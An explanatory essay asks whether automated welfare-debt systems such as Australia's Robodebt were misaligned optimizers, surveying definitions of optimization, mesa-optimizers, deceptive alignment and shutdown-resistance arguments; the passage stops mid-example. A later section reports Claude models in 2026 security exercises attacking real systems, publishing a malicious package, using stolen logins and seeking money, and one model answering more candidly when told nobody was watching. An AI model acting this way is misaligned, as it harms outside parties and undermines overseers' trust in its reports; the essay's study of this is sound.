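# Were Automated Welfare Debt and Fraud Systems Misaligned Optimizers?

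## Why are welfare debt scandals described as AI misalignment?

During the 2010s, several governments automated the search for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits, and the new systems wrongly accused many people of owing money or committing fraud. The best known is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Some writers treat these scandals as cases of misaligned artificial intelligence, meaning software that pursued a goal other than the one people wanted. Others reply that Robodebt's software did simple arithmetic and had no goal, and that if anyone pursued a goal, it was government officials.

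### What the schemes did

Robodebt began with data matching, which compares one person's records in two databases to find discrepancies. Centrelink, the Australian welfare payments service, held the income that recipients had reported for each fortnight. The Australian Taxation Office held their pay for the whole year. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, made a yearly file listing everyone who had received a payment or owed it a debt, along with their partners. The tax office matched the names to its pay records and sent the file back.

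Before Robodebt, a matching system in use since 2004 had produced roughly 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, and officers investigated about 20,000 of them. Robodebt removed the officers from this process. The software spread each person's annual income evenly over the year's fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had declared. If the two differed, it sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct the figure. According to Henman's early study of the scheme, *The computer says ‘DEBT’*, people had 21 days to answer, and if they did not, the calculation stood and the system automatically raised a debt with a ten per cent surcharge. The department then withheld part of the person's current benefits or, for former recipients, used private debt collectors. Around the end of 2016 the scheme was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly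 the number of cases officers had once investigated in a year.

Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, so the average could make a casual worker who had reported everything correctly look overpaid. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that it had no legal basis for debts raised this way, and in May 2020 it announced that it would scrap the scheme and repay 470,000 debts. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them paid a total of about A$751 million. Jenkins (2021) reported in *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds* that the claims ran from July 2015 to November 2019.

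The cost of Robodebt is usually given as the A$1.8 billion settlement that the court approved in June 2021. Most of that sum was false debts that were refunded or cancelled. The new money was A$112 million in interest, including legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The A$1.8 billion figure is also out of date, because Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, set the old settlement aside and approved a new one after a Royal Commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, had uncovered new evidence.

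Two other scandals come up alongside Robodebt. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) records that the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm that counted dual nationality as a risk factor, and that from 2013 to 2019 the authority wrongly demanded that families repay childcare benefits. In Michigan, a system called MiDAS, meant to detect unemployment benefit fraud, accused innocent claimants. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists the resulting case with a figure of US$20 million.

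### Written rules and trained models

"Algorithm" refers to two quite different things in these stories, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) distinguishes traditional algorithms, which are sets of rules that a person designs and programs, from machine-learning models, which get their behaviour by statistical inference from large amounts of data.

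In a rule-based welfare system, a programmer writes an instruction such as "if the averaged income is higher than the declared income, flag the case." Anyone who reads the instruction can work out beforehand how it will affect a given person. To build a fraud classifier, developers instead collect past cases, label the ones that turned out to be fraud, and run a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The model then scores each new case. The developers don't specify how much each fact about a person should count, and they may be surprised by how much it does.

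Robodebt was a rule-based system. Murray and his co-authors call its algorithm comparatively simple and conclude from this that its harms were entirely predictable from the start. The Royal Commission, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described an "extremely rigid" system whose rules, once coded, stayed the same until a person changed them. Governments have long had such software. The Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 5*, part of a committee report on automated decisions, notes that automated decision-making existed before AI and includes systems that just calculate a payment from a formula.

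### The claim and its critics

People called Robodebt an AI failure well before anyone called it misaligned. The Australian Computer Society's magazine ran *Robodebt was an AI ethics disaster* in 2021. In February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, *Robo-debt disgrace shows why AI cannot replace important jobs* (Smith, 2023) used Robodebt and the new chatbots to warn about handing responsibility to machines.

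The stronger claim came that July, in the week the Royal Commission was due to report. A commentator in Crikey, an Australian news site, wrote that the program's goal was to optimize for detecting non-compliance, that engineers had made such systems powerful much faster than they had made them safe, and that Robodebt showed "what can go wrong when AI ambitions are misaligned". But the commentator also said the deepest fault was a misalignment between state administration and democratic values, and blamed the government for choosing to aim a deterrent at its most vulnerable citizens. A government can be badly at odds with democratic values while its software does exactly as instructed, so evidence that the government was misaligned in this sense doesn't show that the software was.

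Readers objected immediately. One quoted a sentence describing Robodebt as a machine-learning program and replied that the whole thing was division by 26. The article no longer contains that description. Another reader compared the software to a hammer and said it had done exactly what its operators intended.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes a more careful claim about the Netherlands. It defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that people can lose control without any machine taking it from them. This can happen when a component works towards a goal that conflicts with the goal of the larger system around it. The paper gives the Dutch system as one example, saying that the system's apparent goal diverged from the intended one because it "presumably" optimized for flagging applicants with certain features of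 nationality and income.

The claim of misalignment is hedged. The word "goal" appears in quotation marks, and AI systems are said to have misaligned goals only "insofar as they can be said to have goals at all". The software's supposed goal is also inferred from the pattern of accusations, which is thin evidence because a score with badly chosen weights and no goal would produce the same pattern.

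Anton van den Hengel, an AI researcher in Adelaide, was the bluntest on the other side. In the Centre for Augmented Reasoning's *Robodebt Needed More AI, Not Less* (2023), he said that the scheme had used no AI, only human decisions applied at scale. The lawyer Raymond Sun told IDM that Robodebt was not technically an AI system, and Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* agrees, though it still presents the scheme as a cautionary tale for AI. Van den Hengel also argued that AI has no ideology and is good at maths, so Robodebt would not have happened if AI had been involved. This is much harder to accept. Murray and colleagues point out that trained models tend to take on the biases in their data, and if Chin and colleagues are right that the Dutch authority used AI to flag families, then a trained system can cause a similar scandal.

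Other critics care less about whether the software counts as AI than about what people used it to do. *A failure of artificial intelligence*, by public administration scholars Graycar and Masters, offers "bureaucratic bastardry" as the alternative diagnosis. It notes that ministers and officials appear to have shared one objective, recovering revenue, and again quotes van den Hengel, who said the technology did the daft thing it was asked to do. Paul Henman of the University of Queensland stated his view in the title of a 2025 article, *Robodebt cultures and useful idiots: why Robodebt was not a techno-failure*. In an earlier study, he had called the scheme a political actor from the start, presented as technical efficiency.

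Yet van den Hengel and Henman disagree about whether the software worked. Van den Hengel says that it did what it was asked very effectively. Henman's early study concludes that the algorithm did not perform as intended or as publicly described, because it raised debts against people who had received exactly what the law allowed them. Van den Hengel is judging the software against the department's instructions, while Henman is judging it against the Social Security Act and the scheme's apparent purpose. Henman also reports that the system could count the same wages twice when an employer appeared under one name in the tax records and another in Centrelink's. This looks like an ordinary bug, since it is hard to see it as a policy anyone asked for or a goal the software was pursuing.

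### What depends on the label

The argument depends mostly on the meaning of three words. An optimizer, in everyday terms, is something that selects or steers towards whatever ranks highest by some objective. For example, satellite navigation compares routes by travel time and finds another way to the same place when a road closes. A printed sheet of directions does neither, even if it usually gets the driver there.

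A proxy is something measurable that stands in for what people want. Chin and colleagues describe a delivery company that pays drivers a bonus for delivering parcels but counts a parcel as delivered whenever the driver scans its barcode at the right address. A dishonest driver can scan the barcode, keep the parcel and collect the bonus. In a welfare department, forecast savings could be the proxy and correct payments the actual goal.

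A system is misaligned when it pursues an objective that differs from someone's, so calling it misaligned requires specifying whose. If Robodebt's software did what ministers wanted, it was not misaligned with them, though it may have been misaligned with the public. That situation would be better described as misuse, in which a system causes harm by serving its operator's wrongful aim.

One well-known argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic is about optimizers. Developers give a system an objective that only approximates what they want, because what they want is hard to specify. As the system gets better at scoring well on that objective, the highest-scoring actions eventually stop being the ones the developers intended. A sufficiently capable system also finds ways around attempts to correct it, because correction would lower its score. Snoswell (2023), in *What is ‘AI alignment’?*,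 reports that advocates of alignment research think the worst outcome could be human extinction.

A misaligned optimizer in a benefits office would be an early, small example of what that argument predicts. It would also suggest that a more capable replacement should be worse. Such a system might discover that letters yield the most when sent to the people least likely to answer within 21 days. A bad rule gives no reason to expect this, since running it on a computer a thousand times faster would only produce the same false debts sooner. Officials can also remove a bad rule, whereas an optimizer with the wrong objective may find a new route to the same result once they block the old one.

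The distinction between AI and simpler automation may matter little to people writing laws. An April 2026 opinion article in The New Daily (2026) concedes that most automated decision-making is far more basic than AI but argues that the same rules should cover both. That seems right for notice, review and appeal, since a person with a false debt needs those whatever produced it. However, one of the Crikey readers thought that blurring the categories could lead people to miss the risks that real AI adds to those of older software.

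Snoswell thinks that talk of alignment dwells on hypothetical future machines and draws attention away from harm that existing systems already do. If the welfare scandals are cases of misalignment, he separates the two too sharply, because alignment would then be about existing harm as well. If they are not, anyone who cites them to support an extinction argument is using evidence from a different problem.

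### Four places to look for an optimizer

Asking whether "the system" was a misaligned optimizer gets nowhere until somebody says which system. There are four candidates.

1. The rule. On this view the averaging software was itself steering towards debts or detections. The Crikey commentator comes closest to saying so, and the observation that Robodebt was simple arithmetic hits this candidate hardest.
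2. The trained model. A fraud classifier has at least been through a process that pushed it towards good scores on past cases, which nobody can say of a rule typed in by hand. Chin and colleagues' reading of the Dutch scandal belongs here.
3. The agency, meaning the government body that commissioned and ran the software. Graycar and Masters point to this one. So, from American evidence, does *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), which finds that political and institutional conditions, above all who bears the cost of false accusations, push a welfare algorithm towards support or control, and that the technical model does not.
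4. The agency and its software together. Perhaps neither qualifies alone, but officials, savings targets, code and automatic letters formed one process that did. Henman's insistence that algorithms are both technical and social leaves room for this, though calling something a joint system does not yet show that it steers towards anything.

The answer may differ between Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan, and in any of them there may have been no optimizer.

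## What must a system do to count as an optimizer?

No definition of "optimizer" yet settles every case. *Defining optimization*, a research group's account of its work, says that people tend to feel they know optimization when they see it, and the group counts an exact definition among its core research problems. Satellite navigation is easy to tell apart from a printed sheet of directions, but thermostats, plants and trained neural networks are optimizers under some definitions and not under others.

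### Goals as a way of predicting

The most permissive view comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who considered in *Intentional Systems* (1971) how a person might predict a chess-playing computer's next move. Tracing the electrical signals through the machine would work in principle but take far too much work. A person could instead read the program and follow its instructions, but the best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to do this. An opponent did better to assume that the machine had goals, such as checkmate and winning pieces, and to work out which move would serve them best. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He considered it a practical choice, neither right nor wrong in itself, because the same person could adopt it to play against the computer and drop it to repair the machine.

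Ten years later, Dennett (1981) went further in *True Believers*, arguing that a system really is a believer if the strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and extensively. His examples run from people down to clams and a thermostat, which turns off the boiler once it "believes" the room is warm enough. The strategy can even help with lightning. An electrician told Dennett he had worked out how to protect a water pump by supposing that lightning wants the best path to the ground and sometimes gets tricked into a worse one.

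If lightning counts as an optimizer even loosely, so does any program that raises debts, and the question of whether Robodebt was one becomes trivial. Bennett suggests a limit in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many different ways, depending on what it senses. Saying that it seeks food shows what those behaviours have in common, which a purely physiological account would not. By this reasoning, the case for saying a thermostat has a goal is weak, because it only opens and closes one switch at one temperature, and the mechanical description already covers that.

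### How unlikely was the result?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, wanted a quantity. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed ranking all the possible outcomes by what the system prefers and then counting how many are at least as good as the one that happened. The smaller the share, the more optimization:

bits of optimization = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the actual one ÷ all possible outcomes)

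Suppose a satellite navigation system chooses among 1,024 routes. If it picks the fastest, only one route in 1,024 is at least as good, so it scores 10 bits. If it picks the 32nd fastest, one route in 32 is at least as good, so it scores 5 bits. Each additional bit halves the share of routes at least as good as the one chosen. A low score is weak evidence of optimization, since a route picked at random has an even chance of scoring at least one bit.

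The formula needs a preference ordering, and an observer who chooses it after seeing the outcome can make anything look optimized. Any particular sequence of thirty coin flips has a probability of about one in a billion. If the observer then supposes that a mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up, the coin scores 30 bits. Yudkowsky's remedy is to accept a supposed goal only if it improves predictions by more than the information needed to state it, and only if no simpler description predicts as well. Saying that a coin wants to land heads fails this test if "it always lands heads" predicts just as much. Describing a system by its goals becomes useful when people interfere with it and can no longer predict its steps, but can still predict where it will end up.

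Two of Yudkowsky's readers raised problems that he did not fully deal with. One pointed out that an outcome can be unlikely by chance and still be evidence against an optimizer. If any real optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result suggests there isn't one, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 attempts. The other asked how optimization differs from wealth and power, which also let people bring about unlikely things. This second problem complicates applying the measure to a government. A department can bill hundreds of thousands of people, which would hardly happen by accident, but the size of the effect may reflect its legal powers more than how well it chooses among options.

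The score also measures an outcome and doesn't identify what produced it. Yudkowsky describes a Toyota Corolla as an optimized object. The car is a very improbable arrangement of metal, but the company that designed it did the optimizing.

### Search on the inside

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by its internal process, regardless of what it achieves from the outside. An optimizer, in this sense, searches through a set of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for ones that score high on an objective that the system itself explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer because it runs no search. It is a product of optimization by its designer, who considered various ways to close a bottle and chose one that worked.

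According to Hubinger and colleagues, most trained models are in the same position as the cap. The training procedure is an optimizer because it searches for the internal numbers that give the least error, but the image classifier it produces generally does no optimizing when given a picture.

Training can, however, produce a model that runs a search of its own, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer, or learned optimizer. Unlike a bottle cap, such a model has its own objective, and training rewards good results without directly setting that objective. In their example, a system is trained to reach the door in a maze, and every door in training happens to be red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, so training doesn't determine which objective the system learns. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, it may skilfully navigate to a red object,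 retaining its ability but not pursuing the intended objective.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways an objective can go wrong. Outer alignment fails when developers reward something other than what they want, and inner alignment fails when the trained model pursues something other than what they rewarded. Only a learned optimizer can fail at inner alignment, because a model without an objective has nothing that could differ from the rewarded one.

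When should anyone expect training to produce such a thing? Hubinger and colleagues offer a rough model. The training procedure has a limited amount of optimization, P, measured in bits. It can spend this on tuning the model for each of N different kinds of situation, or on building a model that does x bits of searching for itself, which costs f(x). Each situation then gets

(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

bits in total. The first part is shared among all the situations, while the second is available in full every time. Suppose that one more bit of internal search costs ten bits of training. If there are four kinds of situation, those ten bits would do more good as direct tuning, which would provide 2.5 bits for each. If there are a hundred, tuning provides only a tenth of a bit for each and search is the better investment. So training is more likely to produce search when the task is varied. Tic-tac-toe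 needs only a few fixed rules, but the best chess and Go systems at the time used explicit search, which their programmers had built in by hand. A preference for simple models pushes the same way, because a general method of finding paths can take less space to write down than every turn in one long maze.

The paper presents this as a toy model with questionable assumptions, and researchers still disagree about what motivations training gives AI systems. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, lists several competing answers: powerful systems may pursue reward itself, follow a collection of habits that depend on context, or pursue some almost arbitrary long-term goal. All of these would produce behaviour that training rewards, so good performance in training can't be used to distinguish them.

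A definition based on search is also hard to apply to a particular model. Hubinger and colleagues concede that people can see little of what happens inside neural networks and that no precise, general definition of an optimizer exists. They do not settle whether a system needs search to have the kind of coherent, unsafe objective that worries them, so definitions based on behaviour remain possible.

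### Pushing the system off course

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, thought the search definition left out too much. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) separates two activities that people call optimization. In selection, a process tries an option, evaluates it, and tries another, and only the final choice counts. In control, there is just one attempt, and every step matters. A heat-seeking missile flies only once, so it has to correct its course as it goes. It may contain a simple model of where its target is without ever searching through alternatives. A plant has no search and no obvious representation of a target, yet it achieves complicated things in complicated surroundings.

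Demski thinks the search definition covers selection but not control. He doesn't think this makes the definition wrong, and he says he is still somewhat confused about the distinction. It may mainly separate two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. But anyone who uses only the search definition will miss some systems that steer outcomes quite powerfully.

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) gives a definition that covers both. An optimizing system tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much wider set of starting points, even when something disturbs it along the way. Flint's first example is a short program that computes the square root of two. It starts with a guess and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error. If somebody overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next steps still bring it to 1.414.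 This only works within limits, because overwriting the guess with a negative number would send the program to minus the square root of two, which minimizes the error equally well. Flint calls the range of starting points that lead to the target its basin of attraction.

Most software has no such tendency. If somebody overwrites an important variable in an ordinary program, the program usually crashes or gives the wrong answer. Billiard balls don't qualify either, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite also fails, because it stays in whatever orbit a push leaves it in. The bottle cap fails because a drop of water outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. Flint also says that a neural network that identifies faces in a single pass is an AI system but not an optimizing system.

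Flint accepts that a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley counts as an optimizer, and treats optimization as a matter of degree, measured by the range of disturbances a system can withstand. The ball still reaches the bottom after a shove, but a fence across the slope stops it. A system that also includes a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can deal with the fence too.

Some readers thought the definition was too broad and others thought it too narrow. One objected that it would put pandemics and runaway global warming in the same category as dangerous AI, though they call for very different remedies. Another described a program that finds the best answer to a mathematical problem in one step, by solving an equation. The program has no intermediate guess to disturb, yet it seems odd to deny that it optimizes. A single calculation of somebody's fortnightly income can be hard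 to classify for the same reason.

Flint's definition also applies to a whole system and doesn't require any one part to do the optimizing. A person trying to make money needs a working liver, but it would be absurd to call the liver a money-maker. Flint compares asking which part optimizes to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. Some systems divide neatly into an optimizer and the thing it acts on, as with a robot and the vase it moves, but others, such as a tree, don't. This matters for the suggestion that an agency and its software might together form an optimizer, even if neither would be one alone.

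### Changing what the actions do

A test based on disturbance doesn't check whether a system's behavior depends on what that behavior achieves. Gravity would take the ball to the bottom of the valley whether or not being there achieved anything. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. If somebody widened the pipe, the rock would stay the same size. A company that sets a price to maximize profit, however, would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. *Discovering Agents* therefore defines agents as systems that would change how they act if their actions affected the world differently.

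In their worked example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, which is 0.7. If it heads left, the probability is 0.3. At this point, nobody could tell a mouse that is after the cheese from one that just has a habit of heading right. But if the cheese is moved so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can find this out over repeated trials, only a mouse that is after the cheese will start heading left.

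The result of the experiment depends on whether the mouse can learn of the change, and on whether the process that made a system is counted as part of it. Kenton and colleagues imagine altering a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will not adjust, so it is not an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it count as an agent together. They say the same about most systems trained by reward. Training in a different environment would have produced a different system, but the finished system has fixed parameters and will generally carry on as before. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

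Matt MacDermott, a co-author of that paper, later led an attempt to turn goal-directedness into a matter of degree. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, build on Dennett's idea that goals are useful for prediction. They choose a possible goal, work out how a system pursuing it would behave at every level of competence, and take the level that best fits the observed behaviour. They then measure how much better this predicts the system's actions than assuming that it acts at random. For one decision with n options, the score is

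average of ln(probability the model gave to the action taken) − ln(1 ÷ n)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Consider a mouse that can see which of two sides the cheese is on and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting model also predicts an 80 per cent chance, so the average is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5, about −0.69. The difference is 0.19. A mouse that always got the cheese would score the maximum of 0.69, and one that moved at random would score zero. Oddly, a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because that is no accident either.

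In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent that had to cross a windy grid without falling off a cliff. When they made the goal easier to reach by enlarging it from one square to four, the agent's score for pursuing the official goal fell, even though it still behaved optimally. Success is weaker evidence that a system was aiming for a goal when many kinds of behaviour would achieve it. This matters in the welfare cases, where a very crude rule can produce many debts.

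The choice of goal matters just as much, because any system that behaves in a fixed way gets the maximum score for the goal of doing whatever it does. Hubinger and colleagues noticed the same problem with the bottle cap, which perfectly achieves the goal of behaving like a bottle cap. For a program that sends letters, the goal therefore has to be something outside the program's own output, such as money recovered or correct payments, rather than sending letters. Records of past behaviour alone aren't enough to calculate the score, because the method requires running alternative behaviours in the same environment. This is another reason to treat the pattern of accusations in the Dutch scandal as weak evidence of a goal.

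### Three tests, a thermostat and a chess program

For deciding whether welfare systems are optimizers, these definitions come down to three tests.

- Search test: the system compares options by an objective that it represents.
- Disturbance test: the system still reaches the same outcome when something pushes it off course.
- Adaptation test: the system would act differently if its actions had different consequences.

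A thermostat and a chess program are enough to show that the tests can disagree.

| | Thermostat | Chess program |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Fails | Passes |
| Disturbance | Passes, within the heater's power | Passes, against opponents it can beat |
| Adaptation | Fails alone; passes together with its designers | Passes if its model of the game includes the change |

The thermostat fails the search test because it doesn't compare options, such as running the heater for ten minutes or for twenty. It only checks whether the room is too cold and closes a switch. It does have an objective, since, as Demski notes, an actual thermostat represents its target temperature. It also handles disturbances well. If somebody opens a window, the heater comes on and the room returns to the set temperature, unless it is too cold outside for the heater to keep up.

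The weakness is obvious if someone reverses the heater so that it blows cold air. The room gets colder, the sensor registers this, and the thermostat keeps the unit running. The thermostat has all the information needed to detect that its action now has the opposite effect, but it has no means of using that information.

The chess program compares options by examining many moves, following each through the likely replies, and picking the one that leads to the best position. Demski describes this as control with selection inside it, since the program gets only one attempt at the actual game but can try as many imaginary ones as time allows. The opponent supplies the disturbances. If the program is missing a pawn, it will usually still beat a beginner, though perhaps not a grandmaster.

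Even a strong optimizer adapts only to changes that reach it, and this program depends on its programmers to supply them. Suppose a new rule returned every captured piece to the board three moves later. If the programmers added the rule to the program's model of the game, it would start making different captures without anyone writing new tactics, because it works out the consequences of each move afresh. Many modern programs also use a trained model to judge positions, and that model would keep valuing captures as it did under the old rules until someone retrained it. If nobody added the rule, the program would keep choosing captures as if they were permanent.

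Counting the designers as part of the system makes the adaptation test far easier to pass. Almost every manufactured object, including the bottle cap, would be different if its makers had wanted it for a different world. If an object passes only because of its designers, the result is about the designers, unless someone shows that they keep watching what the object does and altering it in response. An engineer who adjusts a thermostat every week does this, unlike one who installs it and leaves it alone.

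### What catastrophic-risk arguments add

The chess program is a better optimizer than any person at its one task, but it can't choose to protect its power supply to avoid being turned off. It can choose only chess moves, and its model of the world contains only the board, the pieces and the opponent's possible replies. Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe therefore have to assume more than that the AI is an optimizer.

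The system must also plan in the real world. Demski thinks a system could steer powerfully without any internal search, as a plant does, and might end up severely misaligned with its makers. But it couldn't deliberately behave well until behaving badly would succeed, because that takes a plan. Hubinger and colleagues are similarly most concerned about optimizers whose objectives and methods extend to the real world. The arguments also assume broad ability, including at things the system's developers never trained it to do, because a system that excels only at one narrow task would quickly run out of useful actions.

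The system must also have a model of the world that includes its overseers. Hubinger and colleagues describe the possibility of deceptive alignment, in which a learned optimizer understands what training rewards and behaves accordingly, but only as a means to a different objective of its own. A system with no information about being in training, or about the people who might change it, cannot do this. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues were certain that machine-learning systems of the day did not produce dangerous learned optimizers, but considered it unknown whether future ones would.

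The last step concerns instrumental goals, which are useful for achieving other goals. Kenton and colleagues credit Stephen Omohundro's 2008 work with the idea that systems with very different final goals would converge on some of the same instrumental ones, such as acquiring resources and preserving themselves. Money and computing power help with most tasks, and a system can't complete any task after somebody has shut it down. Correction is a similar obstacle, because a system given a new objective will usually do worse by the old one. A capable planner can work this out without being programmed with a desire to survive.

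This argument applies to some systems more than others. A planner would have little reason to resist shutdown if its objective covered only the next few minutes, or if it correctly judged that resistance would fail. Kenton and colleagues note that Richard Ngo's 2020 account of goal-directedness includes self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility, and is much more demanding than their own. A system can pass the adaptation test with hardly any of these traits.

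Flint's vase-moving robot illustrates the difference between passing the disturbance test and resisting correction. If somebody moves the vase, the robot fetches it back. But if somebody changes a few entries in the robot's memory, it will take the vase somewhere else or stop working. Catastrophic-risk arguments are about systems that would withstand disturbances both to the things they act on and to themselves. When a welfare scheme keeps producing false debts in spite of complaints, the complaints might be disturbances of either kind. Only an attempt to change the scheme itself tests whether it resists correction.

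### An AI agent that kept going

A case from 2026 is closer to these arguments than a chess program is. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examined four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. Each exercise gave a model a fictional target and a piece of secret information to find. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

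In the most serious incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, then used login details from one of the systems that installed it to get into a company's database. To publish the package, the model needed an email address, and to register one it needed a phone number, which cost money. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email service.

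The model did very well on the disturbance test, because it kept finding new routes to the same result. Its response to evidence of harm is more revealing. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear signs that it wasn't. Anthropic's researchers then restarted it from various points in the record and edited what it could see. When they made the signs clearer, the model wrote more often that it might be doing real harm, but it acted in much the same way and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

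These edits amount to a version of the adaptation test. The model changed its methods whenever one stopped working, but hardly changed them when the likely harm to outsiders increased. This is better evidence of its goal than its own statements are, and Anthropic came to a similar view. The company first reported that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise, but later said it had relied too heavily on the models' claims about their beliefs.

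Other Claude models behaved differently. An unreleased research model called off its attack after realizing that the systems were real, but it continued in most reruns. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

The search test is harder to apply. The models' written reasoning shows them considering what to do next, but Anthropic warns that this reasoning leaves out some of what influences a model. It also doesn't show whether anything inside the network compares options by a fixed objective. Judging by their behaviour, though, the models planned over many hours and used a detailed model of the world.

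Anthropic judged the models' conduct misaligned with how it wants Claude to act, describing it as reckless and biased in its reading of the evidence. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercises and no attempts to evade oversight, and in some cases the models tried to end the task. But when questioned afterwards, Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm if the researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answers. The incidents still do not reach the final step in the catastrophic-risk argument, in which a system resists correction to protect its objective. They do include a small example of the step before it, when the model looked for money that nobody had asked it to obtain because it needed an email address.

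## Did Robodebt's averaging rule optimize anything?

Robodebt's software is much easier to test than a modern AI model because its steps are simple enough to work through with a pencil. Government staff applied the same method by hand to 100,000 cases in the year before the online system opened in July 2016, according to *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). Glenn had investigated the scheme as acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who handles complaints about the Australian government.

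### From a yearly total to a debt

Benefits depended on each fortnight's income, but tax records usually gave only a yearly total, so a mismatch between the two could have an innocent explanation.

Before Robodebt, officers looked for that explanation in the 20,000 or so cases a year that seemed riskiest. An officer asked the person for payslips and, if these didn't settle the matter, used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. The officer then entered the pay for each fortnight into a program that calculated any debt. Officers could average a yearly figure only after trying every possible way to get the actual fortnightly figures. The department's guidelines warned that averaging could give the wrong answer if income varied greatly or the person had worked for only part of the year.

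Robodebt turned this last resort into the normal method:

1. The department compared the person's income in the tax office's records and in Centrelink's.
2. If the totals differed, the system sent the letter with the 21-day deadline, then a reminder if the person did not go online.
3. If the person supplied no fortnightly figures, the software divided the income evenly over the fortnights.
4. It compared this average with what the person had reported for each fortnight, and calculated how much less benefit they should have received if the average was right.
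5. It sent a debt notice for the difference, and the usual recovery process began.

In the third step, the software divided a person's pay by the number of fortnights between the employment dates the employer had given, so it might divide ten fortnights' pay by ten. It divided by 26 when the dates covered the whole financial year, so the Crikey reader who called the whole system division by 26 was simplifying. The dates could also be misleading. Glenn gives the example of a student who works for two weeks in each holiday, and whose employer reports one unbroken job from the first day to the last.

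Glenn's account relies heavily on what officials told his office, and they were not always honest. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a senior official in the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the investigation. But the Royal Commission's findings against her concerned legal advice, and Victoria Legal Aid's *Statement of agreed facts* supports Glenn on the arithmetic. According to the statement, if a former recipient had not replied within 28 days, officers divided the person's earnings evenly over the period of employment and compared the result with the reported figures.

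The department knew before the launch that many people would not reply. The Canberra Times' *Robodebt rolled out despite pilot problems* describes a brief on a 2015 pilot of 1,000 people in which 58 per cent of those sent a letter did not respond. Jason Ryman, a director in the department's compliance branch, wrote in an email that May that the department thought such people were "satisfied with the information in the letter". He later admitted to the Royal Commission that some might never have received it.

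Replying didn't necessarily help. According to Glenn, half of the people who made contact during the pilot chose to go ahead with the tax office's figures. One later complainant, Mr S, was a casual security guard who said he had claimed benefits only when he had no work. He confirmed his yearly income online because it was correct, and the system averaged it and billed him A$3,777.43. After he supplied more detail, the debt fell to zero. *Debt by design* (Whiteford, 2021) reports that nearly 70 per cent of debts involved full or partial averaging.

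Whiteford, a social policy researcher at the Australian National University, also points out that the Social Security Act requires the government to prove that a debt exists. Robodebt instead required people to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from six years earlier, although the tax office told people with simple affairs to keep records for only two years. Henman adds that Centrelink sometimes already held the evidence but did not let its officers use it.

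In the test case that ended the practice, the court noted in its orders that the government had evidence against the averaged figures, namely the income people had reported at the time. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* quotes the conclusion that deciding a debt had arisen was therefore "irrational" in the legal sense.

### Three recipients

A simplified income test shows where the false debts came from. Suppose that a person can earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and then loses 50 cents for each further dollar:

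reduction = 0.5 × (fortnightly income − 150)

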